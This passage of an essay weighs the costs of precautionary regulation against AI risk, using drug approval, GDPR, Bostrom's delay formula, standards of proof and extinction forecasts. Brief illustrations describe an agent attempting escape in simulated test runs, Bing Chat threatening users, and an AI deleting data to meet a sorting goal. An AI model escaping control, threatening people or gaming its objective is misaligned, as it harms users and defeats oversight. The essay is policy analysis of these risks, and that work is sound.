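Someone with advanced pancreatic cancer has little to lose from a drug that does nothing and a lot to lose from missing one that works. For prostate cancer, which tends to kill more slowly, the usual standard is too lenient. By this calculation, the FDA is too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others, rather than simply too cautious, as many of its critics say.

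The percentages depend on guesses about how many candidate drugs work and how much harm the useless ones do. They also assume that companies would keep submitting the same drugs. If a quarter of useless drugs for a disease could get approval, companies might submit many more of them, and doctors would have trouble knowing which approved drugs to prescribe. The FDA has drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which let a trial account for earlier evidence. But a commenter in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) complained that the first approach proposed in the draft still starts from the usual error rate.

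Applied to AI, the same method would favour lenient rules for a tool that might help dying patients and can harm only them, and very strict rules for a system that might kill millions of people who get nothing from it.

### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose, people used less heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. Their death certificates would not have mentioned the shutdown. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated the number of these deaths by comparing regions where prices rose by different amounts. In 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population, they attributed about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices.

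Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. That depends on which deaths one attributes to the accident. The Cato Institute's summary of the study gives a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 from the evacuation. Together these slightly exceed the 1,280 deaths attributed to the shutdown in the 21 cities, so the conclusion requires extrapolating to the rest of the country, which would give about 4,600. But the evacuation was also a precaution, and if one counts its deaths that way, the total for precautions is far higher than the total for radiation.

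The reactor shutdown in 2012 was meant to prevent a second accident after the one in 2011, so neither comparison can show that it was a mistake. Judging its worth would require an estimate of how likely a second accident was and how many people it would have killed. The study does show that an emergency measure can kill many people without anyone noticing at the time. It also suggests that the government could have reduced these deaths by subsidising heating for old people while keeping the reactors closed.

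### Apps that nobody made

Software is a closer comparison to AI. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps left the store because of the law, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

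Most of the apps that left had few users, so losing them mattered little. The new apps that were never released matter more, because developers can't tell in advance which will become popular. If one new app in a thousand becomes a hit, halving the number of new apps also halves the number of hits, unless the law mainly discourages bad apps. Using a model of the app market, Janssen and colleagues estimated that in the long run the law reduces the value users get from apps by about a third.

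That estimate leaves out the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect. Users may not have known what the missing apps would have done with their data, so their choices of apps don't show how much the protection was worth. The law also applied to nearly everyone who sold apps in Europe, which makes it hard to find an unaffected group for comparison. The evidence for a fall in new apps is therefore more convincing than the estimate of the net cost.

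### Trial and error as a source of safety

The unrecorded costs described so far are lost benefits, but the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that too much precaution also makes people less safe. He criticised rules that forbid people to try something until they have shown it will do no harm, an approach he called "trial without error". People learn what is dangerous largely by using things and correcting their mistakes, so if they are not allowed to make small mistakes, they will know less when they face a large one.

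Wildavsky also thought that the same technology usually brings both danger and protection, so banning it to remove the danger also removes the protection. An AI model that finds weaknesses in software can help a thief break into a bank or help the bank fix them first. A ban would keep the model from both, but the thief might get one elsewhere.

His broadest argument was that wealth and general knowledge protect people against dangers nobody has predicted. An earthquake near San Francisco in 1989 killed 63 people. One of similar size in Haiti in 2010 killed more than 100,000. Wealth explains much of the difference, and anything that slows economic growth may leave people more exposed to the next disaster. But California also had strict building codes, which engineers had improved after earlier earthquakes, and those codes required builders to put up the strong houses that wealth made possible.

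Wildavsky accepted precautions against dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent. When people can't predict a danger and don't know how to prevent it, which is roughly the position with AI, he recommended relying on society's capacity to recover. But trial and error works only if mistakes stay small and people can trace them. If ten thousand hospitals each try a different treatment, a bad one harms patients in one place and the other hospitals learn from it. But if they all use the same AI model, a hidden fault could harm patients everywhere on the same day. Wildavsky's argument is therefore strong for varied, local experiments with AI but weak for a system that everybody adopts at once.

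Adam Thierer turned similar ideas into a general policy in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that the law should let people experiment with new technologies by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. In his view, courts and existing laws can deal with most problems when they arise. His main example is the internet. In the 1990s the United States protected websites from most liability for what users posted and required no licences, and American companies came to dominate the industry. Those companies also had a large home market and plenty of investors, so light regulation doesn't fully explain their success.

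Thierer would make an exception for harm that is immediate and irreversible or catastrophic. He therefore disagrees with supporters of early AI regulation less about the principle than about whether anyone has yet made a compelling case that AI will do such harm.

### What early rules could cost in AI

Medicine is the usual example of the harm that delaying AI would do. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more breast cancers than those who didn't, with 44% less reading. If a hospital system waits two years to adopt such a tool, some women will learn of their cancer too late.

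Yet a system that reads mammograms can't invent a pathogen or break into a bank. A law that covers only the most capable general-purpose models would exempt it, while one that covers "high-risk" uses such as medicine might not. The number of lives lost to delay depends heavily on which kind of law is passed. Delaying a general-purpose model may also delay its benefits less than it seems. If the model would have helped chemists discover a drug, the drug would still need years of trials, which might be waiting for volunteers or money. But a model used throughout research could speed up thousands of projects at once, and if it were delayed, nobody would record which discoveries came late.

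Early rules may also protect dominant companies. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that stricter drug regulation raised the cost and risk of innovation, and that large multinational companies came to account for a larger share of innovation. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but half from one with $10 million. Legislators can avoid most of this burden on small companies by exempting small developers, as Anthropic's proposal does. But an exemption doesn't help a small company that needs permission to build on a larger company's model, and it gives a growing company a reason to stay just below the threshold.

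A rule can also become outdated as technology changes. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, with duties based mainly on a system's intended use. ChatGPT, which people use for almost anything, appeared in November 2022, and legislators had to add separate duties for general-purpose models. They presumed that a model posed a systemic risk if its developer had used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. From late 2024, developers found that they could also improve a model by letting it compute for longer before each answer, which the training threshold doesn't measure. The Commission can correct the threshold, but companies had already planned around the old rule, and officials had spent years writing it.

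### Measured effects of AI rules

There is little direct evidence so far about the costs of AI rules. Some comes from Italy, where the privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered as people found ways around it.

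A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 programmers, found mixed effects where the earlier version had suggested a clear cost. Without ChatGPT, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. We can't infer the effects of years of restrictions from a ban of a few weeks on an early chatbot. Still, the change in the results is a reason not to rely on the first estimate of a rule's cost.

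Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. The law left employers to judge whether it applied to their tools, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the rest were exempt or were ignoring it. Widespread noncompliance would keep the law's burden on employers small, but it would also mean that the law protected few people.

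Neither case involved a law against catastrophic risk. The laws in California and Europe that cover the most capable models are still new, so any estimate of how much innovation they have prevented is an extrapolation from evidence about drugs, apps or a four-week ban.

### Counting deaths during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate the harm that delaying superintelligence could cause. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could prevent most of those deaths. He compares building one to heart surgery that might kill a patient who will certainly die without it.

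In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left to live. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. Suppose that launching a superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching it would then give each person an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

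That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time, so that waiting makes the launch safer while more people die before it. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk at the start, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

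| Reduction in risk per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Long delays make sense only when research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is slower, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and if it is faster, the risk soon becomes low enough to accept.

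In more detailed versions, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest once they can study a finished system. Under that assumption, he often recommends developing it quickly and pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. This counts against restricting development early, but it also requires a way to pause before that release. He warns that a badly designed pause could push research into secret military projects, or let computing power accumulate so that progress jumps when the pause ends. Pausing too early could also make people unwilling to accept a later pause that was needed.

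The formula overstates the harm of a short delay. A death rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year in today's population, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year. The simplified rate gives the right average lifespan but has people dying far too soon, since most people now alive are young enough to survive a wait of several years. With a more realistic rate, the best delays would be longer and the risk at launch lower.

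A larger objection is that the calculation counts only people already alive. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted everyone who might ever live and reached nearly the opposite result, that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. In his preface to the 2026 paper, he says he set this perspective aside for future work. The earlier model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggested that a risk of a few percent might be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept even more.

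The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides for himself, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls it abhorrent to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances. A reader discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would quote it anyway to argue for going faster. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the perspective as complete, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. That is a reasonable defence of the paper, but not of anyone who cites the 97% figure to oppose a safety test.

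### Disasters that never happened

Supporters of early rules can use Bastiat's argument too, because when a rule prevents a disaster, nobody can name the people it saved. In West Germany, where thalidomide was widely sold, roughly 5,000 children were born with injuries from it. At the same rate, the United States, with more than three times the population, would have had about 16,000. Those Americans are now in their sixties and don't know that a delay at the FDA protected them.

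Peltzman points out that the FDA kept thalidomide off the market under the law in force before the 1962 amendments. The case therefore supports checking that drugs are safe, but it doesn't show that the amendments did more good than harm. A supporter of AI rules likewise has to show that the rule under discussion would have prevented a disaster, not merely that some rule would.

The ozone layer is a better example of acting before proof. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used CFCs, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit CFCs worldwide in 1987, while researchers were still working out what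 had caused the hole. Newman and colleagues (2009) later simulated a world without these limits and found that two thirds of its ozone would be gone by 2065.

Scientists could make that calculation because they understood the chemistry, and companies could develop substitutes for CFCs at a bearable cost. Neither is yet true of AI. The example shows that governments can act successfully on a theory before the worst harm appears, but it is less useful for judging whether a theory about AI is good enough to act on.

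Voters also seem to undervalue prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with government spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. This complicates the claim that officials are always too cautious. Officials have good reason to be cautious about drugs, because people remember drugs that killed patients, but much less reason to spend money or make enemies to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened. The incentives that delay useful drugs may therefore lead governments to do too little to prevent an AI catastrophe.

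### Benefits that arrive late and people who don't live to see them

Both sides can therefore point to losses that nobody records. Supporters of early rules reply that the losses still aren't equal, because people can usually recover a delayed benefit but can't recover from extinction. If humanity would otherwise survive another 10,000 years, and a rule delays all the benefits of advanced AI by ten years, humanity would lose one thousandth of those benefits. The rule would then be worth having if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

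This argument fails for the people who die during the delay, though it is convincing if one thinks of humanity as a single person with a long life ahead. A woman with two years to live gains nothing from a cure that arrives in ten, and her loss is as permanent as it would be in an extinction.

Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day of its launch. A one-year delay would then allow 62 million deaths that AI would have prevented, or about 0.76% of the people now alive. If we count only those now alive and weigh each death equally, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, a reduction of 0.08 points is enough. A 30-day test before release would allow a twelfth as many deaths as a year's delay, and a duty to report accidents may cause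 no delay.

These thresholds are low for someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% and a year of research would lower it by a tenth, but impossibly high for someone who thinks the chance is one in a million. A rule that delays AI without making it safer leads to more deaths, however large the danger is.

The reply also fails if a temporary delay becomes permanent. Bostrom worries that people might extend a pause each time it was due to end. The benefits would then be lost for good, along with the chance to use AI against another disaster, such as a natural pandemic, that struck during the delay. An end date written into the law reduces the risk of a permanent delay, though legislators can always vote to extend it.

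Drug regulators have partly solved the problem of patients dying before a drug is approved by letting some dying patients take drugs that are still in trials. These patients risk mainly their own lives, so others have little reason to object. Governments can make similar exceptions for medical AI systems that endanger only the patients who agree to use them, but not for a system that might kill everyone, because nobody can accept that risk only for themselves.

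## How much evidence is enough, and whether probabilities can supply it

Whether delaying AI by a year is worthwhile or a serious mistake can depend on the probability of extinction. A government therefore needs some idea of that probability, and it must choose a *standard of proof*, which is how strong the evidence must be before it acts. American civil courts usually order a defendant to pay if the claim is more likely true than false. Criminal courts require proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because jailing an innocent person is a worse mistake than making someone pay a debt he didn't owe.

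### Inductive risk

Scientists choose standards of proof too. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this risk forces scientists to make moral judgements. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug didn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the atomic-bomb physicists had needed to be that they wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever explicitly asked themselves that question.

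Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it 99.9% likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. A scientist who declares the batch either safe or unsafe will therefore fail one of them. If she reports the probability instead, each can decide according to how bad a mistake would be.

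Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%. Jeffrey answered that she needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that the objection was among the most serious to his view.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a more practical answer in support of Rudner. Scientists risk error long before they report a probability, when they choose a method, decide what counts as a data point, and interpret the results. Her examples come from research on whether dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, causes cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. The officials who used the results never saw those choices, so they could not weigh them.

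AI testers make similar choices. Suppose a laboratory runs an agent 200 times in a simulated network. The agent clearly tries to escape in 4 runs, and its behaviour is ambiguous in 10 others. A tester who counts only the clear cases will report a rate of 2%, while one who also counts the ambiguous cases will report 7%. Jeffrey is right that the tester shouldn't decide whether the country needs a law. But unless the laboratory publishes the clear and ambiguous cases separately, the legislator who does decide will receive a figure that already reflects whether the tester thinks it is worse to miss an escape attempt or to report a false one.

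### When a rule is worth its cost

A legislator who has a probability can work out whether a rule is worthwhile. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. Without the rule, the expected loss is *pL*. A rule that costs *C* and cuts the probability by a fraction *e* reduces the expected loss to (1 − *e*)*pL*, so the total with the rule is *C* + (1 − *e*)*pL*. This is less than *pL* when *epL* is greater than *C*, or

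*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

Suppose a testing rule costs $1 billion (*C*), the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion (*L*), and the rule would prevent one in five such catastrophes (*e* = 0.2). The rule is then worthwhile if *p* is above $1 billion/(0.2 × $1 trillion), or 0.5%. At a probability of 1%, the country spends $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $2 billion.

A legislator can vote for this rule while thinking a catastrophe almost certainly won't happen, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. But if a government adopted a hundred such rules against a hundred separate dangers, each with a 1% chance of happening, about 99 would never happen. Critics could call each of those a false alarm, even though the policy was a good one.

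The result is very sensitive to how well the rule works:

| Share of the risk the rule removes | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |
| None | No probability is high enough |

If *e* is negative, the rule makes the catastrophe more likely, perhaps by driving research to a country with weaker safeguards. Suppose it raises the risk by a tenth. If the risk was 1%, it rises to 1.1%, and the country takes on another $1 billion of expected loss on top of the $1 billion it pays for the rule. If the risk was 10%, it rises to 11%, and the extra expected loss is $10 billion. The more dangerous someone thinks AI is, the more reason they have to worry about a badly designed rule.

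Nobody knows the value of *e* for any AI law. If there is a 60% chance that the testing rule cuts the risk by 40%, and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, then on average it cuts the risk by 20%, and the threshold is still 0.5%. But those percentages are also guesses. Public debate focuses on how likely the catastrophe is, but an error about *e* matters just as much because the formula multiplies the two.

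### Big bang, low bar

The worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price (2023) thinks this principle needs a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and offers his title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*. Hospitals follow the principle when they examine many people with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack.

Price was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. He argues that *Nature* couldn't have had the expertise to be certain enough to dismiss warnings from some of the field's leading scientists, though he doesn't claim that the warnings are correct. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable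 risk to the species.

This is a good argument for investigating a danger, because an investigation is cheap compared with the possible loss, but it isn't enough to justify a restriction, which may be expensive or useless. The aviation figure is also hard to apply to extinction. An air crash might kill 100 people, and extinction would kill 80 million times as many. If the acceptable risk fell in proportion, it would be about 1 in 800 trillion. No developer could show that a new kind of model meets even the aviation figure of 1 in 10 million.

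Price adds that when one error is much worse than the other, the burden of proof should be lopsided. He would place it on people who dismiss the danger, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict freedom. Either side could cite the criminal courts, which protect defendants from wrongful conviction because they consider it the worse error. But that comparison doesn't show which error is worse in the case of AI.

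### A high standard for drastic policies

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) says that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard." It warns that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. The seventeen academics published the statement in September 2024, while California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed the bill five days later, and also called for an approach rooted in empirical evidence.

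The statement doesn't define "highly committal" or give a figure for the standard. The formula suggests one way to read it. These costs and effects are invented, with the catastrophe again costing $1 trillion:

| Rule | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | $10 million | 2% | 0.05% |
| Testing before release | $1 billion | 20% | 0.5% |
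| Ban | $100 billion | 80% | 12.5% |

A ban needs much better evidence than a reporting duty, as Bommasani and colleagues say. It also has to be better than both the testing rule and doing nothing. A ban costs $99 billion more than the testing rule and removes another 60% of the risk, so it is the better of the two only if the probability is above 16.5%.

But even 16.5% is far below what any court would call proof. If the government waited until a catastrophe was more likely than not, it would reject the ban at a probability of 30%, even though spending $100 billion would then avoid an expected loss of $240 billion. So a high standard is reasonable if it means that more expensive rules need a higher probability, but not if it means the government has to be convinced the catastrophe will happen.

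Bommasani and colleagues also want researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Suppose the chance that terrorists release an artificial pathogen is 1% without AI and 1.2% with it. A legislator who puts 1.2% into the formula will adopt the testing rule. But testing AI models can affect only the extra 0.2 percentage points, so the rule would cost $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $400 million. She might do better to regulate companies that sell synthetic DNA, since that could reduce the whole 1.2%. Marginal risk is less useful for assessing the danger that an AI system escapes human control, because without AI that danger wouldn't exist and there would be nothing to subtract.

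### Bias in the evidence

A demand for strong evidence is fair only if the evidence would reach the government when the danger was real. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that it often wouldn't. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report explaining why Bing Chat, the chatbot it launched in February 2023, threatened some of its users. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice remains in how it describes people. Researchers come mostly from a few countries and may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. Many also depend on the industry. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which a large majority of the computer science faculty had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them.

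When companies disclose incidents selectively, a lack of reported harm is much less reassuring. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model has an 80% chance of causing an incident in its first year, while a safe one never causes any. If companies publish every incident, a year without a reported incident should lower your estimate to about 17%. If they publish only one in four, it should lower your estimate only to about 44%.

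Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against the company's campaign, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also report that five of the seventeen academics behind the 2024 statement had ties to AI companies that the statement didn't disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had founded companies that AI laws might affect. The signatories later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying what these were.

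When the tobacco industry was asking for proof of harm, that proof already existed. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964, after studies that followed hundreds of thousands of people, that cigarettes caused lung cancer. Nobody has comparable studies of AI catastrophe. The tobacco comparison is still a reason to ask anyone who wants more evidence what would change their mind. Undisclosed interests are likewise a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't refute it. Interests can also favor overstating the risk, since a company may profit from a reputation for building something dangerously powerful.

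*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments that people and organisations sent to US agencies about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except private individuals. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but other groups cited their own work at least as often.

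Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies control regulators through superior information. This finding counts against only one form of industry influence. Companies also lobby, testify and speak to the press, and a citation count can't show who paid for the research that a university cites. Tran and colleagues find it awkward that businesses calling for evidence-based policy supply so little evidence themselves.

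Casper and colleagues disagree with the 2024 statement less than the tobacco comparison suggests. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone *substantive rules*, which limit what developers may build or release. But they don't accept it as a reason to postpone *process rules*, which govern how developers work and what they must report, because these rules produce the missing evidence. The statement also favours more transparency. Bills such as SB 1047 are difficult cases because they combine both kinds of rule.

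### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of extinction

More disclosure would help with many AI risks, but it can't provide a record of past extinctions. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every available way of estimating the probability of extinction from AI fails.

Car insurers' records of past drivers are an example of a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. Choosing a class always takes some judgement, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

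A good theory can make up for missing cases. Scientists can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones, and they can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI researchers have nothing similar. Some use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation a human-level system would need, but even an accurate estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the system.

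This leaves personal judgement. We often trust a forecaster with a good record even if she can't fully explain her reasoning, but a record in predicting elections may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ordinary scoring can't detect whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

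One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred is rare enough for G's habit to matter, and on those events it worsens his score by at most 0.0001 on average. Over all events, F's average score is better by about 0.0000003 per forecast, while chance moves individual scores by about 0.3. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident of seeing that F is better. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, it would take about a hundred million.

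These enormous numbers depend on F and G predicting different events. If they predicted the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, so a determined researcher could catch G by asking about rare events alone. But a test on events such as floods and bankruptcies wouldn't show that F knew anything about superintelligence.

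Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there may also be reasons for underestimation but find them less persuasive.

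### The published estimates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds. Nobody could be paid for a correct forecast of extinction, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that in any future tournament these rewards would encourage people to stay close to the medians already published.

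In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. About 15% of those invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

The Forecasting Research Institute published a smaller study in 2024, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI spent weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They also looked for events before 2030 that might narrow this gap, but expected one of the best they found to narrow it by only about one percentage point. All these forecasts predate the incidents of 2026, and they come from different people answering slightly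 different questions, so they don't show whether experts are becoming more worried.

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider them more useful. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The forecasting tournament's superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025 and its AI experts 8.6%, so both groups underestimated the speed of progress. This is a reason to put slightly less trust in the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, but an error about mathematics competitions doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

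The gap between 0.38% and 3% matters only if the threshold, the level of risk at which a rule becomes worth its cost, lies between them. Suppose a testing rule would cost $80 billion between now and 2100, and that each of the eight billion people now alive is valued at $1 million, much less than the figure US regulators use. Extinction would then be a loss of $8 quadrillion. If the rule removes a fifth of the risk, the threshold is 0.005%, and even the sceptics' 0.12% is well above it. If the rule removes only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold is 1%, so the rule is worthwhile on the AI experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. For a fairly cheap rule, better evidence about whether it works may be more useful than another survey about extinction.

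### Replies on behalf of the numbers

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that extinction from AI has precedents if one divides it into steps. First, someone has to build an AI system that surpasses people, and machines already beat every human player at games such as chess. Second, the system's goals have to conflict with ours, and AI systems have already pursued the wrong goal, such as one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. Third, the system has to wipe us out. Invasive species have wiped out native ones, and people have driven many species to extinction. A forecaster estimates the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the probabilities.

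If the steps have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, multiplying them gives 1%. A sceptic who chose 20%, 5% and 1% would get 0.01%, and a pessimist who chose 80%, 50% and 40% would get 16%. Neither set of guesses is absurd, yet the results differ by a factor of 1,600. The method also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as terrorists using AI, and its precedents, such as invasive species, are imperfect because humans design and train AI. Its main advantage is that it shows where people disagree. If the sceptic and the pessimist differ most about the last step, they can focus their discussion on it.

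Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts gave extinction or something equivalent a probability of at least 10%. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% did so, depending on the wording. He argues that when probabilities are unknown, a government should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which wouldn't require estimating them.

Supporters of forecasting add that people who avoid numbers still make estimates, but express them in words such as "negligible" or "serious", which readers interpret differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They tell the story to show that people misjudge such figures. But if she had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known how high she thought the risk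 was.

Numbers also make it easier to see opinions change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, when some commentators still insisted there would be no invasion. The invasion began on 24 February. This shows that forecasts of unusual events can be useful, but these forecasters could draw on Russia's earlier invasions of its neighbours and on reports of troops gathering at the border.

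A more general reply is that if the high estimates are unreliable, the low ones are too. Jeffrey argued, about hypotheses in general, that being unable to justify any number doesn't make zero the right one. Someone who says that a 3% estimate has no evidence behind it can't act as though the probability were one in a million. If a legislator accepts that the $80 billion testing rule would remove a fifth of the risk of extinction, but rejects it because she thinks extinction is too unlikely, she is assuming that its probability is below 0.005%, and she needs evidence for that too.

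She might treat 0.01% and 3% as equally plausible and average them, which gives about 1.5%. The average is close to half of the higher figure and hardly depends on the lower one. This is appropriate if both figures come from careful people, but it means that an alarmist can raise the average more easily than a sceptic can lower it. If she gives 1% weight to the view of someone who is certain of catastrophe, her estimate can't be below 1%.

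### Pascal's mugging

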